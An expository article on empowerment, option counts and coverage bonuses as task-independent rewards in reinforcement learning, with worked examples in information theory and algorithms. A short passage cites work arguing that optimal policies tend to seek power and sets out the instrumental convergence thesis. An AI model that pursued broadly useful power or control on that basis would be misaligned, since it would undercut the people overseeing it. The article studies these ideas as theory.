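# Empowerment, option counts and coverage bonuses as measures of general usefulness

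## Value, goals and information: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, the reward. Designers usually tie the reward to a task, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. Researchers have also proposed rewards that aren't tied to a task and instead encourage the agent to reach situations that would help with almost anything it might later have to do. One of these, empowerment, measures how much the agent's actions can control its future. Others count the states the agent could still reach, or give a coverage bonus for visiting states that are new, rare or varied. People have an informal idea that some situations are good to be in whatever one wants, and each of these rewards turns part of that idea into a number that a program can compute. Judging how well the numbers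 capture the idea requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and information theory.

### Agents, rewards and critics

Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building where a parcel lies behind a locked door and the key hangs on a hook at the far end of the corridor. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the robot's position and whether it holds the key. In each state the robot can take certain *actions* (roll forward, grasp, turn the key), and *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action. A grasp might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the key on its hook. When these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, the states, actions, transitions and rewards together make up what *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) and most of the field call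 a Markov decision process. This condition is why the state has to include whether the robot holds the key. Otherwise, whether the door opens would depend on where the robot had been earlier.

What an agent perceives is called an *observation*, and it often contains less information than the full state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze in which the same picture of a door could belong to many places. The distinction matters because some measures of control count states, while others count only the differences the agent can perceive.

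A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns to every state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the usual way to add them up is the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, as Murphy works out, a reward of 1 at the end of a 15-step route counts for 0.86 at the start, against 0.84 if the route takes 17 steps, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. There is also a more literal reading, in which discounting by γ amounts to supposing that the run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step.

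The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows that policy. The *optimal value* is the highest value that any policy achieves from that state. Reward and value come apart easily. Lifting the key off its hook earns the robot nothing, yet the state of holding the key has a high value, since the parcel is now within reach. Optimal values of neighbouring states hang together through Bellman's equation:

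V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The optimal value of a state is the reward for its best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state, taken as a sum over the possible next states s′. Suppose picking up the parcel gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. If each step is certain to succeed, the state one step before the pick-up has an optimal value of 1, the state before that 0.9, and the one before that 0.81.

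Most agents do not have the transition probabilities and must learn from experience. Many of them learn two things side by side: a policy, which goes by the name of the *actor*, and an estimate of value, the *critic*. After each step the agent takes the reward it has just received, adds the discounted estimate for the state it has reached, and shifts its estimate for the state it left a little way toward that sum. As an update rule this is

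V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where η is a small step size. If all the estimates start at zero, the robot's first successful trip raises only the estimate for the last state before the parcel. The next trip raises the one before it as well, and over many trips the estimates creep back along the corridor until the state of holding the key has a good one too. The actor uses the critic as a baseline, so that actions which turn out better than the critic predicted become more probable. In this arrangement the critic tracks the value of the policy the agent is currently following, which may fall well short of the optimal value, and nothing in the rule refers to any goal except the one that pays.

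### Instrumental value, for one goal and for many

The robot's key is worth having for the sake of the parcel. Philosophers call this instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the wider idea of derivative goodness by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. The chain has to end at something good in its own right, from which everything earlier gets its goodness. An aspirin is good in this derivative way, because it prevents pain. In reinforcement learning, the reward function determines what counts as good in its own right, and value extends that goodness to whatever leads to it.

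"Intrinsic" has different meanings in philosophy and reinforcement learning. In philosophy, intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake. In reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward is one that doesn't refer to a task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines it as a reward that draws only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. A designer who rewards an agent for control over its surroundings therefore makes something that people mostly value as a means into the agent's end.

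Most instrumental goods serve a narrow set of ends. The key to one cupboard helps only a person who wants what is in that cupboard. A master key to the whole building helps its holder with nearly any errand, including errands nobody has thought of yet, and money helps with an even wider range of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the saying "money is power" as an example, and contrast it with a person under physical restraint, who will find most goals harder to pursue. They call an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental when it helps with a whole range of objectives. In Atari games, for instance, staying alive helps both an agent trying to finish the game and an agent seeking only a curiosity reward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that a broad spectrum of intelligent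 agents would be likely to pursue such broadly useful things whatever their final goals, a claim now known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

*Generalized instrumental value* is the usefulness of a state across many possible goals. It comes in degrees and depends on which goals are considered and how much weight each gets. Even money doesn't help someone whose only wish is to own nothing. Calling a state useful "in general" therefore always depends on an assumption about how goals are distributed, which is often left unstated. Turner and colleagues make this assumption explicit by assigning probabilities to the different reward functions an agent might have. They then average the best achievable value over this distribution and normalize the result to get power-averaged value.

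*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins with the observation that most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open and without comparing the lives they might lead with and without one. They would likewise say it is better to be rich than poor, or free than in prison. Salge and colleagues suggest that people rely on a proxy, something like a sense of being prepared. They also suggest that preparedness can be measured without listing any goals, only from how the world responds to an agent's actions and how much of that response the agent can sense. This measurement requires information theory. They present their larger claims about organisms and evolution as hypotheses that the work so far does not settle.

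### Bits, mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory began with work on telegraphs and telephones. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and set aside its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The unit of information is the bit, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit, and N such devices can store N bits because together they have 2^N possible positions.

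*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. For n possible outcomes, it is largest when all are equally likely, and then it equals log₂ n bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads would usually be right.

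Now take a box with two buttons and a lamp. The left button always turns the lamp red and the right button always turns it green. Someone presses at random, each button half the time. Before a press, the colour is as uncertain as a fair coin, 1 bit. To an onlooker who sees which button goes down, no uncertainty about the colour remains. The difference between those two amounts is the *mutual information* between button and lamp:

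I(button; lamp) = H(lamp) − H(lamp | button) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Here H(lamp | button) is the average uncertainty about the lamp that remains after seeing the button. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the lamp gives as much information about the button as seeing the button gives about the lamp.

If the wires inside the box are cut and an internal coin toss sets the colour, the lamp still has 1 bit of entropy, but knowing which button was pressed removes none of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the lamp always glows red instead, the mutual information is 0 − 0 = 0 bits. Both results are zero because the buttons don't affect the colour. If a loose wire lets the buttons set the right colour nine times in ten, and the buttons are pressed at random, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

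Mutual information depends on the presser's habits as well as on the wiring. Even with the working box, someone who presses left nine times in ten produces only 0.47 bits, and someone who always presses left produces none, since the lamp is then always red. *Channel capacity* takes the habits out. It is the largest mutual information between an input X and an output Y that any choice of input probabilities can give:

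C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

The working box has a capacity of 1 bit even if nobody touches the right-hand button, and the box with the cut wires has a capacity of 0 bits whatever anyone presses. Shannon makes the same point about a teletype with 32 symbols, each carrying 5 bits. At n symbols per second, its capacity is 5n bits per second, which is its maximum rate whether or not anyone sends that fast.

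Salge and colleagues define empowerment as a capacity of this kind, with the agent's actions as the input and what it later senses as the output. The number of bits would be the same whether the red lamp signaled a prize or an electric shock.

### The antechamber

One small environment shows many of the differences between the measures. An agent stands in an antechamber with k buttons, where k is 1, 4 or 32. Each button always leads to a different room, which the agent can never leave once it enters. The agent cannot wait in the antechamber, because every action there is a button press.

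The antechamber gives no reward. Each room gives a fixed reward at every step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so one room's reward gives no hint of another's. Turner and colleagues would call the rooms terminal states, because every action taken in a room leads back to the same room. Their worked examples use the same reward distribution, which they describe as the one with maximum entropy. Roughly, this means that among distributions over that range, it involves the fewest assumptions about which rooms will be good.

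Suppose that k = 4, γ = 0.9, and the rewards drawn for the rooms are 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. A room that gives reward r at every step forever is worth r / (1 − γ) to an agent inside it, so the second room is worth 9. The optimal policy moves from the antechamber to that room in one step, so the antechamber's optimal value for this draw is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A policy that presses buttons at random gets an average reward of 0.5 per step once inside a room, so the antechamber's value under that policy is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

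The same values can be calculated from the *state occupancy*, the discounted share of future time that a policy spends in each state. With γ = 0.9, an agent starting in the antechamber spends a share of 0.1 there and 0.9 in whichever room it picks. A policy's value is the sum of each state's share times its reward, divided by 1 − γ, so the best policy again gets (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 8.1. This form is useful because it separates the occupancy, which depends on the policy and the layout of the building, from the rewards, which depend on the goal.

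Each new draw amounts to a new goal. If the next draw gives rewards of 0.7, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the second button, which was the best, now leads to the worst room, and the optimal policy presses the first, although the building has not changed. Informally, 32 doors ought to be better than four, and four better than one, for an agent that does not yet have its goal, provided that it learns the rooms' rewards before it has to press. Otherwise the extra doors add nothing on average, because a blind choice among 32 rooms is no better than a blind choice among four. Measures can differ on how much better the larger antechamber is and on whether the improvement levels off as k grows.

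The first question is whether the explicit measures agree with general usefulness, both in how they rank states and in how they affect agents trained on them. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that empowerment leads to behaviour that is beneficial for a range of goals. Turner and colleagues argue that their own measure, an average over goals, matches intuition in some situations where empowerment does not. The second question is whether agents trained without any such measure learn something like one anyway. A critic that learns only from task reward must still estimate the value of holding a key, which can open more than one door. Ordinary training may produce something like empowerment or power-averaged value, or the critic may learn only what the key is worth for this parcel.

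## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can control its future

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed empowerment as a replacement for the utility functions that engineers write to specify which situations an adaptive system should prefer. An engineer has to design such a function for one body and one task, adjust it until the behaviour looks right, and start again when either changes. Living things partly avoid this problem through homeostasis, the regulation of quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar, but evolution still has to determine which quantities matter for each kind of creature. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single function that would apply to any body and that an agent could work out from its local surroundings.

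Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, gives the board game Othello as a precedent. Strategy improved sharply once players discovered that having more moves available, which they called "mobility", is on average an advantage. Sugar around a bacterium, social status in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account seem to work the same way, since each gives the bacterium, chimpanzee or person more possible actions. Simply counting actions would be a poor measure, though, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Channel capacity accounts for both problems. By this measure, an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control, so it has less than an agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states.

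### The definition, part by part

The n-step empowerment of a state s is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

The input to the channel is the agent's next n actions, taken together as one message. An agent with five actions that looks three steps ahead has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible messages. The output Sₙ is the agent's sensor reading after the last action, which is the state if the agent can perceive everything. The channel is the probability of each reading given the action sequence and the starting state, which the environment determines. As with the box with two buttons and a lamp, taking the maximum means the result doesn't depend on how the agent usually acts.

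What the agent knows about its starting state matters as well. Suppose that somebody tosses a coin every morning and, on heads, swaps the wires of that box so that the left button turns the lamp green. The box offers 1 bit of control whichever way it is wired, but an agent that doesn't know the wiring has 0 bits, because each button turns the lamp red half the time. More generally, according to Salge and colleagues, an agent's average empowerment is at least as high when it knows the state as when it knows only part of it, and at least as high when it knows part of it as when it knows nothing. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggest in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) that an agent could build up this knowledge from its own history of actions and sensor readings.

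The channel must also describe what actions cause. If an agent puts up an umbrella whenever clouds gather, its umbrella use correlates with rain, and treating that correlation as a channel would wrongly suggest that the agent controls the weather. Choosing actions at random, independently of everything else in the system, removes this error.

The maximizing distribution is a tool for measurement, not a description of what the agent does. It is similar to a test signal that an engineer sends only to measure a communication line. Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining that someone has removed the agent's controller and is studying the "empty shell" of the body that remains. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) applies the measure to people whom a robot assists. It likewise describes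 the maximizing distribution as a device for scoring the state, not a model of what the person will do.

An agent that seeks empowerment typically calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next and takes the action that leads to the highest. In a hall with one door to the antechamber with 32 buttons and another to a broom cupboard, such an agent always chooses the antechamber. The maximizing distribution there gives each button a probability of 1/32, but the agent uses that distribution only to calculate the antechamber's score, not to choose a button. The rooms behind the buttons all score zero because nothing the agent does in them changes anything, so the agent would stay in the antechamber without pressing a button if the rules allowed it to wait.

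### Deterministic worlds

When every action sequence has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to a count. Written out as a difference between two entropies, the mutual information is

I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s) = H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ, s)

In a deterministic world the second term is zero. The first is largest when all reachable final states are equally likely, and the maximizing distribution can always arrange this by dividing its probability equally among those states, whatever number of sequences leads to each. The result is

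Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable states reachable in n steps)

The antechamber with one button therefore has an empowerment of 0 bits, the one with four buttons has 2 bits, and the one with 32 buttons has 5 bits. These values hold for every horizon of one step or more, because the agent never leaves the first room it enters. Doubling the buttons always adds one bit, so going from 32 buttons to 64 adds as much as going from one to two. Empowerment grows without limit as buttons are added.

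For an agent on an endless square grid that can step in four directions or stay put, Klyubin and colleagues derive an n-step empowerment of log₂(2n² + 2n + 1) bits. One step gives log₂ 5, and five steps give log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 five-step sequences, but they lead to only 61 different cells, and the capacity depends only on the number of cells. If the agent had to move at every step, it could reach only 36 cells after five steps, because each move would take it to a cell of the opposite colour, as on a chessboard.

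### A noisy channel by hand

When actions have random outcomes, empowerment is no longer the logarithm of the number of reachable states. For example, an antechamber might have two buttons. The good button always leads to room 1, while the worn button leads to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. The agent can reach two rooms, so counting reachable states would give 1 bit.

Let q be the probability of pressing the worn button. The agent then ends up in room 2 with probability q/2. Once it is known that the agent pressed the good button, no uncertainty about the room remains, and once it is known that it pressed the worn one, a full bit remains. Writing h(x) for the entropy of an event with probability x,

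I = h(q/2) − q

This gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits at q = 0.5 and 0.610 − 0.3 = 0.310 bits at q = 0.3. The mutual information is highest at q = 0.4, where it is 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. The best test signal uses the worn button less often than the good one because the worn button's outcomes are less informative.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, informally describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states that an agent can bring about. Raising 2 to the power of the empowerment in bits recovers that number. Here it is 2^0.322 = 1.25, so the two rooms behind these buttons count as only 1.25 rooms that the agent can reach reliably.

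### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Setting a derivative to zero finds the maximum for two buttons, but with hundreds of sequences researchers usually turn to an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It improves a guess at the best action distribution, round by round:

1. Start with some probability for every action sequence, usually the same for all. None may be zero, because the later steps only multiply probabilities and could never bring a zero back to life.
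2. Work out how probable each outcome s′ is under that distribution. Call this p(s′).
3. For each sequence a, compute how far its own outcomes differ from this average: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ], summed over the outcomes. A sequence scores high if its results are rare under the others.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.
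5. Average the scores, weighted by the probabilities. This is the current estimate of the empowerment. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

In the antechamber with the worn button, the first guess presses each button half the time, which puts the agent in room 1 with probability 0.75. The good button scores log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. The worn button scores ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208. Step 4 then shifts probability toward the good button, and the process continues:

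| Round | Probability of worn button | Score, good button | Score, worn button | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

As the good button is pressed more often, its results become less distinctive, so its score falls and the other button's score rises. The process settles when the two scores are equal.

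Maximizing matters more in some cases than it did here, where the starting guess was already within a few percent of the answer. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks actions uniformly, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, which would suggest that the agent has hardly any choice. The capacity is 1 bit, because the maximizing distribution gives the last action half the probability.

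The gap between the uniform and capacity measures can also widen as the horizon grows. In one small environment, a state offers two actions with distinct outcomes, but most long action sequences end in a trap. The effective number of outcomes from that state falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps when measured with uniform sequences, but stays at 2 when measured by capacity.

They also map a larger example, a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid in which a fifth of the moves go astray. Three-step empowerment ranges from roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes. It is generally higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners, and it rises around a waiting passenger, where picking the passenger up adds an outcome that the taxi can't produce elsewhere.

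Exact computation is slow for long action sequences. Each further step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions, so five actions give 125 sequences over three steps and nearly ten million over ten. In Jung and colleagues' version, the work per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. They kept to three or five steps, and in some tasks held each action for several simulator ticks so that the same number of sequences covered more time. Other researchers prune the sequences or replace the enumeration with learned estimates.

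### How far ahead to look

The definition leaves n open, and different values of n give different maps of the same world. Klyubin and colleagues computed the empowerment of every cell in a ten-by-ten maze. Because the maze is deterministic, their figures convert directly into numbers of reachable cells:

| Steps | Empowerment, lowest to highest (bits) | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 to 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
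| 2 | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 to 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

With a horizon of one step, only adjacent walls matter, so a cell in a tiny closed room may have the same empowerment as one in an open field. With a horizon of ten steps, empowerment roughly tracks how central a cell is, as measured by its average distance to the rest of the maze. The agent can therefore learn something about the whole maze from a search of limited depth. This is not guaranteed, however, because a box or trapdoor just beyond the horizon has no effect on the empowerment value.

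Looking much further ahead creates the opposite problem. Once n is large enough for the agent to get from any cell to any other, every cell in the maze scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and an agent guided by empowerment has no reason to prefer one to another. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) shows this in another gridworld, where empowerment is nearly uniform across cells at 32 steps but not at one, three or five. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that nothing in the world stands out for them.

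Schneider and colleagues respond by adding up the empowerment at all horizons, with less weight on the longer ones:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λ E₂(s) + λ² E₃(s) + …

The sum runs to the length of the episode, and λ is a weight of at most 1. A horizon at which every state has the same empowerment adds the same amount to each state's total, so the differences from shorter horizons remain. The designer no longer has to pick one n, but still has to choose λ, which determines how much a nearby wall matters relative to a distant door.

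A longer horizon also doesn't always raise the score. In Jung and colleagues' small environment, another state has an effective 1.71 outcomes at one step, 2.17 at two and only 2.02 at five. The agent there has to choose all its actions in advance, and random events have more opportunities to disrupt a longer sequence.

### What the agent can sense

Empowerment counts only the influence that reaches the agent's own sensors. In another experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, the grid contains a box that the agent can push, and the agent looks five steps ahead. If its sensor reports only its own position, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as on the empty grid. If the sensor also reports the box's position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. This corresponds to about 221 combinations of agent and box positions, compared with 61 positions of the agent alone. The actions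 have the same physical effects in both cases, but the second sensor lets the agent distinguish more of the results. When the box is too heavy to push, sensing it makes no difference, and empowerment is slightly lower near the box because it blocks some paths.

Likewise, if the antechamber has four buttons but two of the rooms look alike, the agent can distinguish only three outcomes, so its empowerment falls from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) states more generally that empowerment over observations never exceeds empowerment over states, and that the two are equal only if the sensors distinguish all the final states that the best test signal uses.

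A designer therefore has to decide which differences should count. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* gives the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. Both actions lead to the same page, but they differ if the agent also feels which hand has moved. Richer sensors can also make the measure uninformative. If a sensor records every action the agent has ever taken, the agent can tell all its action sequences apart, so every state gets the same maximal score. The measure also counts trivial effects as fully as useful ones. An animal in the dark that can produce a flash and see it gains empowerment, even if the flash is of no use to it. These cases weaken the claim that empowerment needs no task-specific design. The formula stays the same across systems, but choosing the sensors requires some of the knowledge that used to go into a utility function.

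### Fixed sequences and policies that react

The original definition is *open-loop*: the agent chooses all n actions in advance and carries them out whatever happens. Most agents instead observe before each action. Salge and colleagues knew of this limitation but expected that *closed-loop* empowerment, which lets the agent react to what it observes, would differ little in most scenarios and take much more computation.

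A variation on the box with swapped wires shows how large the difference can be. The agent takes two steps. During the first, a coin toss decides whether the wires cross, and an arrow lights up briefly to show the result. During the second, the agent presses a button, and at the end it sees only the lamp. Either button, if chosen in advance, turns the lamp red half the time, so open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that reads the arrow before pressing can choose the lamp's colour, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

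*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a gridworld in which an agent guided by open-loop empowerment ends up in the wrong place. A narrow corridor opens onto a square whose cells alternate in colour like those of a chessboard. On one colour the only safe moves are left and right, and on the other they are up and down. Any other action drops the agent into a trap from which it seldom escapes. Moves also fail at random, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on and falls into a trap. Exact open-loop empowerment is therefore lower in the square than in the corridor, and it drops further as the sequences get longer, so an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor. But an agent that sees the colour of its cell before each move can cross the square safely, and the number of places it can reliably reach grows roughly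 quadratically with the time allowed. Gregor and colleagues compare this with a city, which people cross safely every day though nobody could do so by following a list of steps drawn up in advance.

They also compared the two approaches in noisier versions of ordinary gridworlds. In the largest, a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, the open-loop agent had about 4.7 effective destinations and the closed-loop agent 45.9. Both figures come from trained networks, so part of the gap may reflect how well each network learned. The exact calculation for the dangerous square avoids this problem and is enough to show that Salge and colleagues' expectation fails where noise can lead into traps.

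Researchers have two ways to include an agent's reactions in the formula. Gregor and colleagues change the input by having the agent choose a skill instead of a list of actions. A skill is a complete policy with a code that stays the same whatever happens while the policy runs, so ordinary mutual information between the code and the final state still measures only the code's influence on that state.

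The other way keeps individual actions as the input, and then mutual information can mislead. Suppose the box's buttons are dead, the lamp changes colour at random, and the agent always presses the button that matches the last colour it saw. The record of presses and the record of colours will share nearly a bit per step, yet the agent controls nothing. *Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, leaves out this backward influence:

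I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ) = Σ I(A₁:ᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁:ᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the current observation Oᵢ beyond what earlier observations provide. Every term is zero for the agent with the dead buttons. In 2011, Philippe Capdepuy redefined empowerment as the largest directed information that any reacting policy can achieve. Abel, Bowling and colleagues extend this definition to any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), and *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) adopts their version. Abel and colleagues also use a conservation law, under which the mutual information between the records of actions and observations is the sum of the influence of actions on observations and the influence of observations on actions. They call the second influence plasticity.

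### Endpoints and whole trajectories

Directed information, as Capdepuy used it, makes a second change by including every observation along the way, not only the last. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the closed-loop capacity over the whole trajectory is at least as large as the open-loop and endpoint versions. Neither change can lower the score, because the maximum is taken over policies that include fixed action sequences, and the trajectory includes the endpoint.

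On the open grid, all 3,125 five-step sequences trace different paths, so the score rises from 5.93 bits to log₂ 3125, or about 11.6 bits. In the antechamber, the score stays the same because each button still produces exactly one trajectory. Whether the additional bits matter depends on the goals the agent might later have. Most tasks concern only where the agent ends up, and for them two routes to the same cell are one option. Other goals concern the path itself, such as "never enter the room", an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues.

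The box with the arrow shows that the larger number can also measure something other than everyday control. If the output includes both the arrow and the lamp, even the agent that presses blindly scores 1 bit, although it still can't turn the lamp red at will. It gets that score because anyone who saw both the arrow and the lamp could work out which button it had pressed.

Empowerment can also be defined for cases between a single action and a whole trajectory. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines a general form with three settings: how long the agent acts, how long the gap afterwards lasts, and how long a stretch of states then counts as the output. With one action and a very long gap, this form is related to the Lyapunov exponent, which chaos theory uses to measure how fast small disturbances grow. The paper's version covers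 only disturbances that the agent can produce.

### Noise in continuous spaces

In a gridworld, different action sequences can end in the same cell. But a robot arm's angle can take any value in a range, so two slightly different pushes will almost never leave it at exactly the same angle. Without noise, every action sequence would have its own outcome, and every state would have the highest possible empowerment. Jung and colleagues therefore added random noise to deterministic simulations, justifying it as a stand-in for the limited precision of real sensors and motors.

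The chosen amount of noise also affects the result. If there is too little, all outcomes count as distinct and the empowerment map levels off at its maximum, while too much blurs the outcomes together, so the agent seems to have no influence anywhere. The right amount depends on how far apart the actions push the system, which depends on the horizon and the time step. Jung and colleagues chose these settings for each task by trial and error, and write that they had no full analytical understanding of how to choose them better.

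A formula from Tiomkin and colleagues makes it possible to see what the noise does. They assume weak actions and Gaussian noise, so that the system responds to the actions in a roughly linear way. Its response then splits into separate directions, each with its own sensitivity ρ, and the empowerment in bits is

C = max of Σ ½ log₂(1 + ρᵢ σᵢ), with all the σᵢ adding up to P

P is the total strength of the control signal, σᵢ is the share that goes into direction i, and everything in the formula is measured relative to the noise. With P = 1, a state that responds in one direction with sensitivity 16 scores 2.04 bits, and a state that responds in two directions with sensitivity 4 each scores 1.58. Cutting the noise variance to a hundredth has the same effect as raising P to 100, which raises the first score to 5.32 bits and the second to 7.65. A single strong effect therefore scores higher than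 several weaker ones when the noise is heavy, but lower when it is light. A designer who adjusts the noise until the behaviour looks sensible may be changing which states the agent prefers as well as the scale of the scores.

### Potential and effective empowerment

So far, this section has discussed the control an agent could exert. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call this *potential empowerment*, a property of a state. They distinguish it from *effective empowerment*, the control that a particular set of skills does exert. Capdepuy drew this distinction in 2011, but researchers often call both "empowerment".

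Ji and colleagues explain the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The top has high potential empowerment because the robot can reach the land on every side from there. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays in that position of control. An agent that maximizes effective empowerment exercises its control by learning skills that each take it down by a different route, so that an observer could tell which skill it was using from where it ends up.

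Their definitions use skills in place of fixed action sequences. They also replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, which makes the final state S₊ a draw from the discounted state occupancy. For a set of skills π with codes Z, all equally likely,

E_eff(π, s) = I(Z ; S₊ | s)

and the potential empowerment of s is the highest value that any set of skills achieves from there.

In the antechamber with four buttons, and with γ = 0.9 as before, the room the agent enters accounts for 0.9 of its discounted future. A set of four skills, one for each button, has an effective empowerment of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. This is 0.2 bits short of the full 2 because the run may stop before the agent leaves the antechamber. No other set of skills does better, so the potential empowerment is also 1.8 bits. A set that uses only two of the buttons has an effective empowerment of 0.9 bits. If every skill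 presses buttons at random, the agent still visits all four rooms, but the effective empowerment is 0 because the choice of skill has no effect on which room it enters.

The discount factor γ replaces the horizon. Ji and colleagues used a gridworld divided in two by a wall with a narrow door. With a γ of 0.5, potential empowerment is high at the door and in the middle of each half. With a γ of 0.95, the high values concentrate around the door, where the agent can go to either side.

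The better of the two measures of preparedness depends partly on what the agent can learn. Gregor and colleagues argue that an option is useless to an agent that can't learn how to carry it out. On that view, potential empowerment overstates the options of a beginner at the piano, because it counts every sonata that the keyboard allows. But an agent that scored states only by its present skills would avoid any place it had not yet learned to use. Gregor and colleagues conclude that the agent should head for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning. This expected control lies between the two measures and is harder to compute than either.

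The distinction matters in practice because nearly all the methods that work with camera images and many-jointed robots maximize effective empowerment, usually from a fixed starting state. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximizes potential empowerment in these settings. An agent trained this way can learn many skills without learning to prefer states where many skills are possible.

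## Counting reachable states and rewarding coverage

"Having options" can mean that an agent can reach many states from its current position, that many action paths lead onward, or that the agent has already visited many states. These three counts can easily differ. Suppose the antechamber has six buttons, four leading to room 1, one to room 2 and one to room 3, and the agent has entered only room 1 in its earlier runs. It can reach three rooms by six paths, and it has visited one. If somebody removes the button for room 3, the agent can reach two rooms by five paths, but the number it has visited does not change. Reachable states and onward paths describe a position and would be the same for any agent there, while visited states describe one agent's history or, averaged over many runs, its policy.

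Empowerment is the channel capacity from actions to future states. When actions have deterministic outcomes, it equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Coverage bonuses mostly concern the states an agent has visited. Designers usually add them to a task reward that the agent would otherwise rarely encounter, so their main purpose is to make the agent explore. Whether a bonus also measures how useful a state is depends on what it computes.

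### Counting visits

The simplest coverage bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has visited a state:

r = c / √N

Here c sets the scale. If c is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains the square root. An agent's uncertainty about what happens in a state also shrinks as 1/√N when it gathers samples, so the bonus stands in for what the agent doesn't yet know. Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman had used a bonus of this form in 2008, counting state–action pairs, with a guarantee on how far the agent could fall short of the best policy. A bonus that fades as fast as 1/N can't provide such a guarantee, because the agent stops exploring too early.

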